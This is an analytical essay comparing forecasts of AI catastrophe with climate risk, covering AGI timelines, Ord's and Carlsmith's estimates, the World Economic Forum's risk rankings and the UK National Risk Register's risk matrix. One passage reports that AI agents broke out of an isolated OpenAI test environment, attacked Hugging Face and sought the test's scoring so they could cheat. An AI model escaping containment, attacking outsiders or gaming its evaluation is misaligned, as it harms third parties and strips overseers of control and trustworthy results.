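Loss of control becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more capable, so forecasts of when AGI will arrive help estimate how much time is left. In April and May 2026, FRI asked its panel about AGI, this time with a demanding definition. The system must outperform a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

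In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Since the 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, the experts' forecasts imply an overall chance of roughly 40% by then (0.8 × 0.5). The same rough calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

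The AI Futures Project, a small research group, expects major changes within years rather than decades. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* reports that the forecasters who wrote the scenario moved their dates later during 2025, and that two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier still.

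Much of the difference from FRI's panel comes from what each group is forecasting. The AI Futures Project's model predicts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. An automated coder could arrive while AI still did badly in law or nursing administration. The project treats it as an early milestone because AI that writes its successors' code could speed up later AI progress. Anyone who doubts this speedup will expect a longer wait between automated coding and AGI.

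The methods differ too. The AI Futures Project extrapolates from measurements of the "time horizon", which is how long a software task a model can complete with a given reliability, counted in hours of expert human work. FRI's panellists make their own judgements, and those about time horizons look too cautious. The longest horizon at 80% reliability rose from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3 hours 6 minutes in May, when METR, which measures horizons, added a new Anthropic model.

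The median expert gave an even chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Growing from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, so the horizon will reach eight hours in early 2027 if it doubles every six months. Taking until 2030 would mean a doubling time of about three years. Most of the panel's answers probably predate the May result, which came out three days before the survey closed. Even so, rapid progress on software tasks with clear goals doesn't guarantee rapid progress in every office job.

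The wording of a question can shift forecasts by more than the gap between these two groups. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when every occupation would be automatable, they didn't give an even chance until 2098. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar gap of more than 69 years in an earlier survey, and warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

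### What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of an isolated test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers running the test did not know it was happening. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, to investigate. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents.

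AI systems well short of FRI's definition of AGI have already taken coordinated, unauthorised action against outsiders, which some people had expected only in the distant future. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

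The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents broke into computers to do well in a test, and people found out and investigated. To cause extinction, an AI system would have to be able to kill people on an enormous scale and keep doing so while governments and armies tried to stop it. The July attack did not test either ability.

It isn't clear that such incidents should raise the forecasts for 2100. They weaken the argument made in the tournament that AI will do no harm because it has no ill intent, since the agents did harm without apparently wanting to hurt anyone. But some of FRI's panellists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The attack was one of the events that led the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to call for slower development. If the companies follow through, early failures will have made a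 later disaster less likely.

### Two direct comparisons with climate change

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known estimates that put the risks from AI and climate change on one scale. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. His total from all causes was 1 in 6.

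Ord defines an "existential catastrophe" as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which includes extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation and permanent rule by AI. The definition excludes disasters from which humanity could recover, however large. His climate figure therefore doesn't count the hundreds of thousands of people who already die each year from extra heat, and it wouldn't count a famine that killed 100 million. Ord's hundredfold difference concerns only the worst outcomes, so it can't show which risk will kill more people by 2050.

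Both numbers are Ord's own judgements. He has explained the AI figure as roughly a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that humanity does not come through it safely. The climate figure is low because he looked for ways warming could end humanity's prospects and found none that seemed likely, although he could not rule them out. Physics at least limits how hot the world could get, but the 20% has no similar support, so the AI estimate could be wrong by a much larger factor.

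RAND, the research organisation that produced the self-driving studies, compared the risks but gave no numerical estimate for AI. In 2022 Congress required an assessment of global catastrophic risks, and the Department of Homeland Security then asked RAND to review six of them. The table summarises the conclusions about two of the six from *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024).

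| | AI | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Deeply uncertain, and dependent on human decisions | Warming of 2°C is likely; the chance of more than 4°C is below 1% |
| Main consequences | Worsens other catastrophic risks, destabilises society and may disempower people | Death, disruption, damaged ecosystems and slower economic growth |
| Evidence | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Reliable temperature predictions for the near term, weaker ones for later decades and tipping points |
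| Next ten years | Risk appears to be rising, but by an unknown amount | Risk appears to be rising |
| Recovery afterwards | Not applicable, because nobody knows what form the harm would take | Expand existing disaster response |

Willis and colleagues consider 2°C of warming catastrophic for some places and regions but not for the whole world. They say warming above 4°C could be catastrophic globally, but they give no period for the "below 1%". The table's likelihood comparison is therefore between a temperature and an unknown, so it can't show which catastrophe is more probable.

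The last row may be more useful to a planner. Governments have dealt with floods and heatwaves and can prepare to recover from worse ones. They can't stockpile supplies for an AI catastrophe without knowing what it would be, so almost all the effort has to go into prevention. The incidents of 2026 have added some data since RAND's review, mostly about how AI agents escape supervision, but the likelihood of a global catastrophe is still just as uncertain.

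### Are the numbers worth anything?

Sceptics say that a probability without data behind it is only an opinion that looks like a measurement. Some forecasters share the worry. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) acknowledges that feedback on such forecasts is slow and that good early indicators are hard to find. According to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton says that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is not unreasonable, but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

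Breaking the question into steps makes a forecast look more rigorous, but small changes in the steps can transform the answer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended would do more than about $1 trillion of damage. Hadshar gives his four steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

- People can build AI systems capable of planning and seeking power (65%).
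- They have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
- Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (40%).
- Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%).

Multiplying them gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, or about 14%. Lowering each probability by 15 percentage points would give 4%, and raising each by 15 points would give 33%. Few people could confidently rule out 25% or 55% in place of Carlsmith's 40%, so the data can't show whether the risk is modest or one in three.

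People have to decide how to respond to the risk even if its probability is unknown. A government that spends nothing on AI safety for that reason has in effect treated the risk as too small to matter. Stating a number at least lets others see the assumption and challenge it. Carlsmith divides his estimate into steps, which also shows what would change it, such as evidence that safe systems are easy to build.

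Imprecise forecasts can still be useful if the whole range supports the same decision. In 2022, superforecasters and experts disagreed widely about AI, but when FRI asked how they would allocate an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers to preventing existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share of each. But the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear risk first when they were asked to allocate a full budget of $50 billion from scratch.

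The sceptics are right that these estimates are too imprecise for fine distinctions. The difference between medians of 2.13% and 4% doesn't justify ranking AI below nuclear war. Treating the risk as negligible would be equally hard to justify, because every group's median estimate in the table for the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is above 2%, even among the superforecasters, the less worried group. But the forecasters' agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because they had read many of the same earlier estimates, which may have made their answers more alike.

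### Probability, severity and timing

Group medians for the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 range from about 2% to 12%. For extinction by 2100, they range from 0.38% to 3%. Individuals and selected groups have given much lower and much higher estimates. The lowest extinction estimate for 2100 or later that Hadshar lists is 0.0005% by 2120, while Williams's estimate is 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or slowdown. AI researchers' median of 10% covers disempowerment as well as extinction and has no deadline.

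A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, almost ten times the 83 million deaths that Bressler calculated for a century of severe warming. Extinction would kill about 8 billion and prevent all future generations from being born. Permanent disempowerment might kill nobody, and its severity depends on how much people value governing themselves. Lesser harms, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that kills 50 people, are much more likely than any of these.

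AI agents have already taken unauthorised actions, but AGI as FRI defines it may be decades away. Extinction would be irreversible, and a lasting loss of control might be too. If reliable safeguards take ten years to develop, work on them would have to start by 2037 to be ready for AGI in 2047, and should have started in 2020 to be ready for AGI in 2030. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has said that people had decades to respond to climate change but may not have as long to respond to AI.

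People can gain time by slowing the development of AI, but it is harder to gain time against warming that past emissions have already caused. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. A company that slows down alone may be overtaken, so the time gained depends on whether its rivals slow down too.

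## The World Economic Forum survey: one list for two years, another for ten

Most people who estimated the danger from advanced AI were answering questions about AI or human extinction. Setting priorities also requires comparing AI with floods, recessions and wars. The World Economic Forum, a Swiss organisation that brings business and political leaders together in Davos every year, asks people to score all of these risks in one survey. Its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks 33 global risks by severity, first over the next two years and then over the next ten.

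### How the Forum makes the lists

The Forum collected answers between 12 August and 22 September 2025 and kept 1,302 of the 1,564 it received. Of the respondents, 38% worked in business, 24% in universities and 13% in civil society, with about 10% each in government and international organisations. More than half lived in Europe or Northern America and only 5.6% in sub-Saharan Africa, which includes some of the countries where researchers expect heat to raise death rates most.

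Respondents answered three main questions about the risks, as the World Economic Forum explains in its notes on method:

- Which one of the 33 risks is most likely to cause a material crisis on a global scale in 2026?
- How severe is the likely impact of each risk over two years, from 1 (low) to 7 (high)?
- How severe is it over ten years, on the same scale?

The Forum ranks the answers to the current-year question by number of votes. For the two-year and ten-year questions, it takes a simple average of the scores from 1,105 people. Anyone who scored every risk over both periods gave 66 scores. The Forum discards responses completed in under two minutes, but this removes only the most careless ones.

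The respondents come from the Forum's own network, so they aren't a random sample of experts. Daily Maverick's *Environmental risks zoom to the fore at the World Economic Forum* (2020) says the main criticism of the survey is that it works as an echo chamber for a privileged and fairly uniform group. The Forum reports broad agreement between business, government, universities and civil society, but a network can attract like-minded people from different professions.

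Sustainability in the Digital Age's *Global Risks Perceptions Report 2021* surveyed scientists about the 35 risks in the Forum's 2021 survey to test whether outsiders answer differently. According to a summary by Future Earth, the scientists rated both the likelihood and the impact of the risks higher than business and economic respondents did. Higher scores for every risk need not change their order, so this is only weak evidence against the rankings.

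### Where the four risks stand

None of the four risks has an entry that matches it exactly. The table shows the closest ones.

| Entry | Crisis in 2026 (share of votes) | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather events | 3rd (8%) | 4th | 1st |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 13th (2%) | 24th | 3rd |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8th (4%) | 30th | 5th |
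| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th (7%) | 2nd | 4th |
| Cyber insecurity | 9th (3%) | 6th | 8th |
| Lack of economic opportunity or unemployment | 11th (2%) | 13th | 14th |

AI ranks 30th on the two-year severity list and fifth on the ten-year list, the largest rise of any risk. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents either see AI's harms as distant or count them under more immediate risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. The two-year rank reflects respondents' view of AI if they think its harms are distant, but understates their concern if they count those harms under other risks.

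AI also came 8th in the vote on crises in 2026, although it ranks 30th for the two-year period that includes that year. The counting method can explain this, because one ranking counts votes and the other averages scores. Suppose one person in ten thinks AI is the greatest danger and gives it a 7, while the other nine give it a 3. AI gets 10% of the votes, which is enough for a high place when the votes are split among 33 risks, but its average score is only 3.4. In the real survey, about 50 votes were enough for 8th place.

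The unemployment entry covers jobs displaced by automation, but also stagnant wages, weaker workers' rights and jobs lost in the shift to clean energy. Its rank therefore doesn't show how worried people are about automation alone. Answers also varied by country in a separate 2025 survey, in which the World Economic Forum asked more than 11,000 business leaders to name the five biggest threats to their own countries over two years. Unemployment and lack of opportunity came first in Angola, Botswana and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. AI was among the top five in 20 of the 116 economies, although it ranked 30th in the global survey.

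Self-driving vehicles are not on the list. The Forum defines a global risk as one that would harm a significant proportion of the world's economic output, population or natural resources, and crashes by today's small fleets fall far short of that. Ordinary road crashes are not on the list either, although they kill more than twice as many people a year as the Lancet Countdown estimates heat does, so a risk's absence from the list is poor evidence that it does little harm.

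### Severity without probability

Respondents rate severity by scoring the "likely impact" of each risk, a phrase they can interpret in at least two ways. Suppose two people agree that AI has a 5% chance of causing a disaster that deserves a 7, and that otherwise its harms deserve a 3. One scores the disaster as if it had happened and answers 7. The other weights both scores by their probability and answers 3.2 (0.05 × 7 + 0.95 × 3). Their average is 5.1, close to the 5.28 that AI received for the ten-year period, but it doesn't match either person's answer.

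The Forum used to ask about probability separately. In the 2017 edition, respondents rated likelihood from 1 to 7 and impact from 1 to 5, according to *Global Risks Landscape 2017* (2017) from Zurich, an insurer that was a partner in earlier editions of the report. The 2021 survey also had separate scales. The Forum then redesigned the survey, and its *Global Risks Report 2022* (2022) lists no question about likelihood. The current-year question partly replaces the likelihood rating, but it covers only one year and each respondent's first choice.

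A score for likelihood would still be less useful than a percentage, because people disagree about what "very likely" means. Some governments use numerical bands instead. The Forum's scores include no measure of probability, so nobody can calculate an expected loss from them.

The severity scale also has no unit. One respondent may give a 7 to a risk that could kill a million people, and another may reserve it for human extinction. The first respondent can't score extinction any higher. The scale therefore hides the differences between very large harms, which are central to any comparison of advanced AI with climate change.

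The AI entry covers any negative consequence of advances in AI, from a biased hiring program to a permanent loss of human control. AI's high score in the Forum's survey doesn't conflict with the low probabilities that forecasters gave for an AI catastrophe, because the forecasters were considering deaths on an enormous scale, while many of the Forum's respondents may have had much milder harms in mind.

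The ten-year limit also excludes most of the harm from long-term climate change. Respondents still ranked critical change to Earth systems, which includes the collapse of ice sheets, third over ten years. An ice sheet would take centuries or millennia to collapse, so some respondents were probably scoring the chance that the world passes a point of no return by 2036 rather than the damage done by then.

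### Small gaps between places

A ranking shows the order of the scores but not the distance between them. On the ten-year list, AI ranked 5th with an average score of 5.28, geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar measures against other countries) ranked 19th with 4.57, and frontier technologies such as quantum computing ranked 25th with 4.30. AI and frontier technologies are 20 places apart but differ by only 0.98 points on the seven-point scale, or about 0.05 points per place.

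Chance alone could move a risk by a place or two. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an average from 1,105 people has a margin of error of about 0.09 points either way (1.96 × 1.5 ÷ √1,105), or nearly two places at the average spacing between risks. This margin doesn't account for any bias from surveying an unrepresentative network.

Respondents expect worse harm from AI over ten years than over two. Its average severity score rises from 3.50 to 5.28, which is too large a difference to be chance. But the survey can't reliably show whether they consider AI the fourth, fifth or sixth most severe risk.

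### How categories change the order

Suppose a town asks residents to score three dangers (storms, crime and fire), and storms come first. The next year the town replaces "storms" with floods, wind and landslides. The table shows two possible results, with the scores for crime and fire unchanged.

| Place | One entry for storms | Three entries, high scores | Three entries, lower scores |
|---|---|---|---|
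| 1st | Storms (5.6) | Floods (5.5) | Crime (5.2) |
| 2nd | Crime (5.2) | Wind (5.4) | Fire (5.0) |
| 3rd | Fire (5.0) | Landslides (5.3) | Floods (4.9) |
| 4th | | Crime (5.2) | Wind (4.6) |
| 5th | | Fire (5.0) | Landslides (4.3) |

Even if residents' opinion of crime stays the same, its rank depends on how they score each kind of storm. If they still consider each kind very serious, storms take the first three places and crime drops to 4th. If they give each kind a lower score because it does only part of the damage, crime rises to 1st.

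The Forum treats climate change as a "structural force" behind many risks, so its list spreads the effects of warming across extreme weather, food and water shortages, disease, migration and other entries. In the ten-year ranking, five of the top ten risks are environmental. If extreme weather were the only environmental entry and the other scores stayed the same, AI would rise from 5th to 3rd.

AI's harms are also spread across several entries. Misinformation and cyber insecurity rank well above AI over two years, and AI can worsen both. The Forum's 2024 survey offered "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" as an option for the current year, but its severity list had separate entries for AI and misinformation. The 2026 edition's chapter on AI includes job losses among the main dangers, but respondents could also count them under unemployment. A single entry for everything AI makes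 worse might rank higher than 30th over two years, but nobody can calculate its score from the separate entries.

Changes in categories may also explain some movements between editions. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) included cybercrime in "crime and illicit economic activity", but in 2026 the Forum moved it into the definition of cyber insecurity. Crime then fell from 15th to 29th on the ten-year list, the largest fall on that list. Respondents may have become less worried about crime, but moving ransomware and online fraud to another entry probably contributed.

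In the World Economic Forum's full list for 2023, "employment crises" ranked 19th over two years and 23rd over ten. The broader entry that has since replaced it ranks 13th and 14th, respectively. The wider definition, rather than growing concern about jobs, may explain part of that rise.

### Evidence or news

Changes in the rankings do not always seem to follow new evidence about the risks. The clearest apparent example is infectious disease, which fell from 6th to 27th in the ten-year ranking between the 2022 and 2023 editions, although Covid-19 had killed nearly 6.6 million people and nothing suggested that another pandemic had become much less likely. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2023* (2023) attributes the fall to pandemic fatigue and people's tendency to focus on "fresh, recent and more visible crises".

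The change in method may also have contributed. In 2022, respondents chose and ranked nine of 37 risks, with higher positions earning more points. In 2023, respondents estimated the severity of each of 32 risks. A risk that a large minority puts near the top can rank high under a points system but low when everyone scores it.

The 2025 and 2026 editions are easier to compare because they used the same severity question and nearly the same list of risks. In the two-year ranking, geoeconomic confrontation rose from 9th to 1st after a year of trade disputes. The rise was partly a response to evidence, since governments had imposed new trade barriers. Extreme weather fell from 2nd to 4th, and critical change to Earth systems fell from 17th to 24th.

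A risk can fall in the ranking because a new one rises above it, even if people are just as concerned about it as before. But the World Economic Forum reports that the average two-year scores of all the environmental risks also fell, even though 2024 had been the hottest year on record. The trade disputes may have drawn respondents' attention away from the environment. Some of the change could also be because the two editions had different respondents.

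The ten-year list changed less at the top. Extreme weather and biodiversity loss kept the first two places, and AI rose only from 6th to 5th. News therefore seems to influence the two-year list more, at least for these risks.

AI's longer history in the rankings is harder to interpret. The 2023 edition included it in "adverse outcomes of frontier technologies", which ranked last over two years and 18th over ten. That survey ended on 5 October 2022, about eight weeks before ChatGPT's release. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) gave AI its own entry. By 2026 AI ranked 5th over ten years, while the remaining frontier technologies had dropped to 25th. The rankings can't show how much of AI's rise came from its greater capability, its greater prominence in the news or its separate category.

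The latest survey also closed about ten months before AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. AI's 30th place on the two-year list therefore doesn't reflect the best evidence so far that AI systems can cause harm outside their operators' control.

### What the survey is for

The Forum says its report "does not offer predictions". It describes a range of possible futures, including worst cases, to help leaders prevent and manage emerging risks. In Scientific American's *The Future of Global Risk*, one of the designers of the report's original method says it provides a basis for better-informed decisions about risk.

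The survey can help with those decisions by showing which dangers influential people worry about and which they may be neglecting. It is much less useful for dividing a budget, because a danger's higher rank may reflect recent news or a narrower category. Budgeting from the two-year list could also lead leaders to fund whatever already has their attention and neglect slower dangers until those become crises.

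The ten-year list is a better starting point for risks that take years to prevent. A government that waited for AI to reach the top of the two-year list before drafting safety rules might have less than two years to finish them. Replacing power stations takes decades, so even a ten-year list gives too little warning for much of the harm from climate change.

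## The UK National Risk Register: a grid that leaves out slow risks

In its *National Risk Register 2026*, the UK government estimates the likelihood and impact of risks and plots them on a grid, or risk matrix. The World Economic Forum's respondents score severity but not probability. The register is the public version of a classified assessment and has 95 entries, including pandemics, floods and cyber attacks.

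A minister told Parliament on 14 July, the day the register came out, that the speed of climate change and of AI's development demands attention, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). Neither climate change nor AI has its own place on the grid, because the government assesses slow risks separately.

### How a risk gets its place

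Officials start by writing a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the river flooding scenario, a large urban area floods for two weeks and loses services such as electricity for several weeks. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill. According to internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials use these scenarios to plan for emergencies and to assess every risk on the same basis.

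Officials then estimate the chance of that scenario and put it in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% or above 25%. The estimate covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only the next two for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, because these threats change faster.

Officials rate the impact of each risk as minor, limited, moderate, significant or catastrophic. They consider harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The overall rating depends mainly on the most severe consequences, so a risk that does great damage in one area may get the same rating as one that does great damage in all seven. Experts from industry, universities, charities and local bodies review the results.

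The two periods make some entries hard to compare, because equally likely events can fall in different bands. Suppose a cyber attack and a flood each have a 2% chance of happening in any year. The attack has a 4% chance over two years, which puts it in the 1–5% band. The flood has a 9.6% chance over five years, which puts it in the 5–25% band.

### Heatwaves, floods and cyber attacks on the grid

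The table shows some of the entries closest to the risks compared here, with a few others for scale.

| Entry | Likelihood | Period | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5–25% | 5 years | Catastrophic |
| Terrorist attack in a public place | Above 25% | 2 years | Significant |
| Low temperatures and snow | 5–25% | 5 years | Significant |
| High temperatures and heatwaves | 1–5% | 5 years | Significant |
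| Coastal, river and surface water flooding (three entries) | 1–5% | 5 years | Significant |
| Cyber attack | 5–25% | 2 years | Moderate |

The 1–5% chance of a heatwave refers only to the worst-case scenario. The Cabinet Office's *High temperatures and heatwaves* describes the 2023 version of this scenario, in which temperatures exceed 35°C on five consecutive days and the heat affects 50% to 70% of the population. Deadly heatwaves are much more likely than this scenario, as the UK has had several since 2022. UKHSA (2026), the government's health security agency, estimated that two hot spells in May and June 2026 led to 2,877 deaths.

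That is much less likely than a single 40°C day, which has about a 25% chance over five years if the odds in Britain's climate risk assessment stay constant.

The grid therefore shows only part of the danger from heat. Suppose the worst-case heatwave would kill 10,000 people and has a 3% chance of happening within five years. Its expected loss over that period is 300 deaths, about a tenth of the number UKHSA estimated for two hot spells in one year. Kaplan and Garrick's curve would include ordinary heatwaves as well as the extreme one, while the register plots a single point on it. Officials chose a separate scenario for cold weather, so its higher band doesn't show that cold is the greater danger.

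Three years earlier, heatwaves and floods also had a likelihood of 1–5% and a "significant" impact, according to IEMA's *National Risk Register highlights climate and biodiversity crisis as key threats* (2023). The government acknowledges in its guide that warming has made extreme heat more likely. But the 1–5% band is so wide that the chance of the heatwave scenario could have risen from 1.1% to 4.4% without moving the entry to another cell.

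AI affects the grid through other entries, such as cyber attacks, which the government expects AI to make faster, more efficient and easier for less skilled people to launch. Neither unemployment nor self-driving vehicles is among the guide's most significant risks. A new entry for "digital resilience failure" draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update disabled computers in many countries. A bad update to a large self-driving fleet could cause a similar failure on the roads.

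### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The government calls a risk acute if it is a discrete event that needs an emergency response, such as a fire or a flood. A chronic risk is a continuing challenge that erodes the economy, security or way of life over many years. Climate change and the effects of AI are both chronic by this definition.

Chronic risks had a section in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023), but in July 2025 they got a separate publication, the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It covers 26 risks under seven themes: security, technology, geopolitics, the environment, society, biosecurity and the economy. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science developed a method with three steps:

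- They reviewed the literature on each risk and asked experts in government and universities to challenge their findings.
- They used existing government scenarios and held workshops to explore how the risk might develop.
- They mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another.

None of these steps produces a probability or an impact score, and the list is ordered by theme rather than importance. The government's reason is that probabilistic methods work less well for systemic, long-lasting risks. This makes sense for the likelihood of climate change, which is already happening. It is a weaker reason for leaving out severity, which the official climate assessment scores even for slow harms.

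The analysis has entries for climate change and for "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence". It treats climate change partly as a cause of acute risks, since it makes severe weather more likely and more damaging. Job automation has no entry of its own. The closest entry, "ongoing skills shortages and mis-matches", is mainly about employers who can't find suitable workers, rather than graduates who can't find a first job because firms use AI instead.

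The government's analysis links AI to jobs in an example about cyber attacks. AI-designed ransomware makes attacks more frequent and more serious, and firms try to hire more people to defend their systems, but too few have the skills. AI creates vacancies in that scenario, whereas the studies of young workers suggest that it may be reducing the number of openings.

The scenario is part of an exercise for businesses and other organisations. They choose several chronic risks, possibly at random, and write short accounts of how these might combine. They then trace the consequences from one year ahead to 20 years or more, and pick the three most important responses. This could help a firm find weaknesses it had overlooked, but a finance ministry couldn't use it to decide whether to spend its next billion pounds on AI safety or flood defences.

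### A question about losing control of AI

In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the government keeps all the risks in the register under review. He added that the 2025 register and the Chronic Risks Analysis already treat AI as a chronic risk, and that the technology department's own AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios.

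Jarvis did not say yes or no. When the new edition came out five months later, the additions the government announced included interference in democracy and cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, but not loss of control over AI.

The government had given a similar answer about the climate. Asked how the register took account of tipping points, Jarvis (2025) replied in *Climate Change* that it concentrates on emergencies over the next two to five years and treats climate change as something that can make them worse. A sudden loss of control over AI might be such an emergency, but the collapse of an ice sheet over centuries clearly isn't.

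### Should slow risks be on the grid?

Emergency planners need to know how many hospital beds a disaster will fill and for how long. They can estimate this for a heatwave scenario but not for "climate change", which has no start date and affects everything from harvests to power cables. Adding climate change to the grid would count some harms twice, since heatwaves and floods are already on it. A heatwave also needs different remedies from the warming behind it.

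However, the short horizon can hide risks that need early preparation. Suppose a danger has no chance of occurring in the next five years and a 30% chance in the five after that. Today it belongs in the lowest band, if it appears at all. If protection takes eight years to build, the country needs to start now, but the grid will show a high likelihood only when it is too late to finish.

The government tries to reduce this problem by connecting the two assessments. Officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks could worsen it. Jarvis (2026), in *National Security*, adds that the government encourages policymakers to identify linked and compound risks, such as a cyber attack during a flood. But these connections only help with slow harms that end in an emergency, and a gradual fall in the hiring of young people could do lasting damage without causing one.

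AI also fits the division badly. The government sensibly puts climate warming in the Chronic Risks Analysis and the heatwaves it causes in the National Risk Register. The same rule would put AI's gradual effects in the Analysis and its sudden failures on the Register's grid. The grid includes cyber attacks, but the known entries assume that people carry them out. AI agents carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which was a discrete event that needed an urgent response.

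It would be hard to write a reasonable worst case for such an event because nobody knows what form a much larger loss of control would take. Human extinction would probably fail the government's test, which excludes highly unlikely extremes. A smaller scenario, in which agents spread through hospital or banking systems and resist removal, could be specific enough to plan for.

### What a cell hides

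Even for acute risks, the grid is an unreliable guide to which danger does more harm. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Tony Cox (2008) noted that organisations used risk matrices in areas from highway construction to climate change, though little research had tested whether they improved decisions. He calculated that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

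Three invented dangers show two of the problems. Suppose, for this example, that "significant" means between 500 and 2,500 deaths.

| Danger | Chance in five years | Deaths if it happens | Cell | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1,000 | 1–5%, significant | 10 |
| B | 4.9% | 1,000 | 1–5%, significant | 49 |
| C | 6% | 600 | 5–25%, significant | 36 |

A and B are in the same cell, but B is almost five times as likely and so has almost five times the expected loss. If their death tolls also differed by the full range of the impact level, the expected losses could differ nearly 25-fold. C is in a higher cell than B because it is slightly more likely, yet its expected loss is lower. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which a matrix ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order.

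Mistakes of this kind are most likely when the more probable danger is the less severe one. If one danger is both more likely and more severe, any sensible grid will rank it at least as high as the other. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the conditions Cox worked out under which a matrix can agree with a numerical ranking.

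The problem is greatest at the edges of the grid. The lowest likelihood band includes both a 1-in-600 chance and a 1-in-a-million chance. The top impact level, "catastrophic", has no upper limit, like the top score in the Forum's survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 median forecasts for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 were 0.1% and 0.3%. These would put that outcome in the two lowest likelihood bands, beside national disasters thousands of times smaller.

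People may also misread the scale. Each of the middle bands starts at five times the probability of the one below, but the government numbers the bands from 1 to 5, which makes the steps look equal. Moving a danger down one band might cut its probability from 15% to 3%, a drop of 12 percentage points, or from 0.6% to 0.12%, a drop of less than half a point.

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants that used the British register as a model. Some participants saw a risk matrix and others read a short paragraph with the same information, and then they compared flood risks. The matrix was not always better than the text. People understood the matrix better when its bands had the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The register's 2026 grid still uses the labels 1 to 5, but it also prints the percentages.

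### Planning for emergencies or dividing a budget

Defenders of risk matrices value them mainly for the discussion they prompt, which the risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) says can be more useful than the rating itself. He adds that a matrix gives a group some consistency and a quick overview. Talbot agrees with Cox that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them, but he criticises how Cox's paper defines consequences. Better definitions would remove some disagreements about where a danger belongs, but B and C would still appear in the wrong order because of the width of the bands.

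The order of the risks matters less for emergency planning, because the government plans for consequences that many risks share, such as a loss of electricity or a surge of patients. A hospital needs a working generator whether a flood or a cyber attack cuts the power, so it can prepare without knowing which is more likely. A plausible worst case is more useful here than an average, because a generator that can meet only average demand will fail in a severe emergency.

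The Cabinet Office describes the register as a planning tool, not a prediction, which supports this defence. But the guide also claims that its consistent method lets organisations "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions". Cox's criticism applies to that claim, because the grid can separate a pandemic from a minor local accident but can't accurately compare dangers in neighbouring cells.

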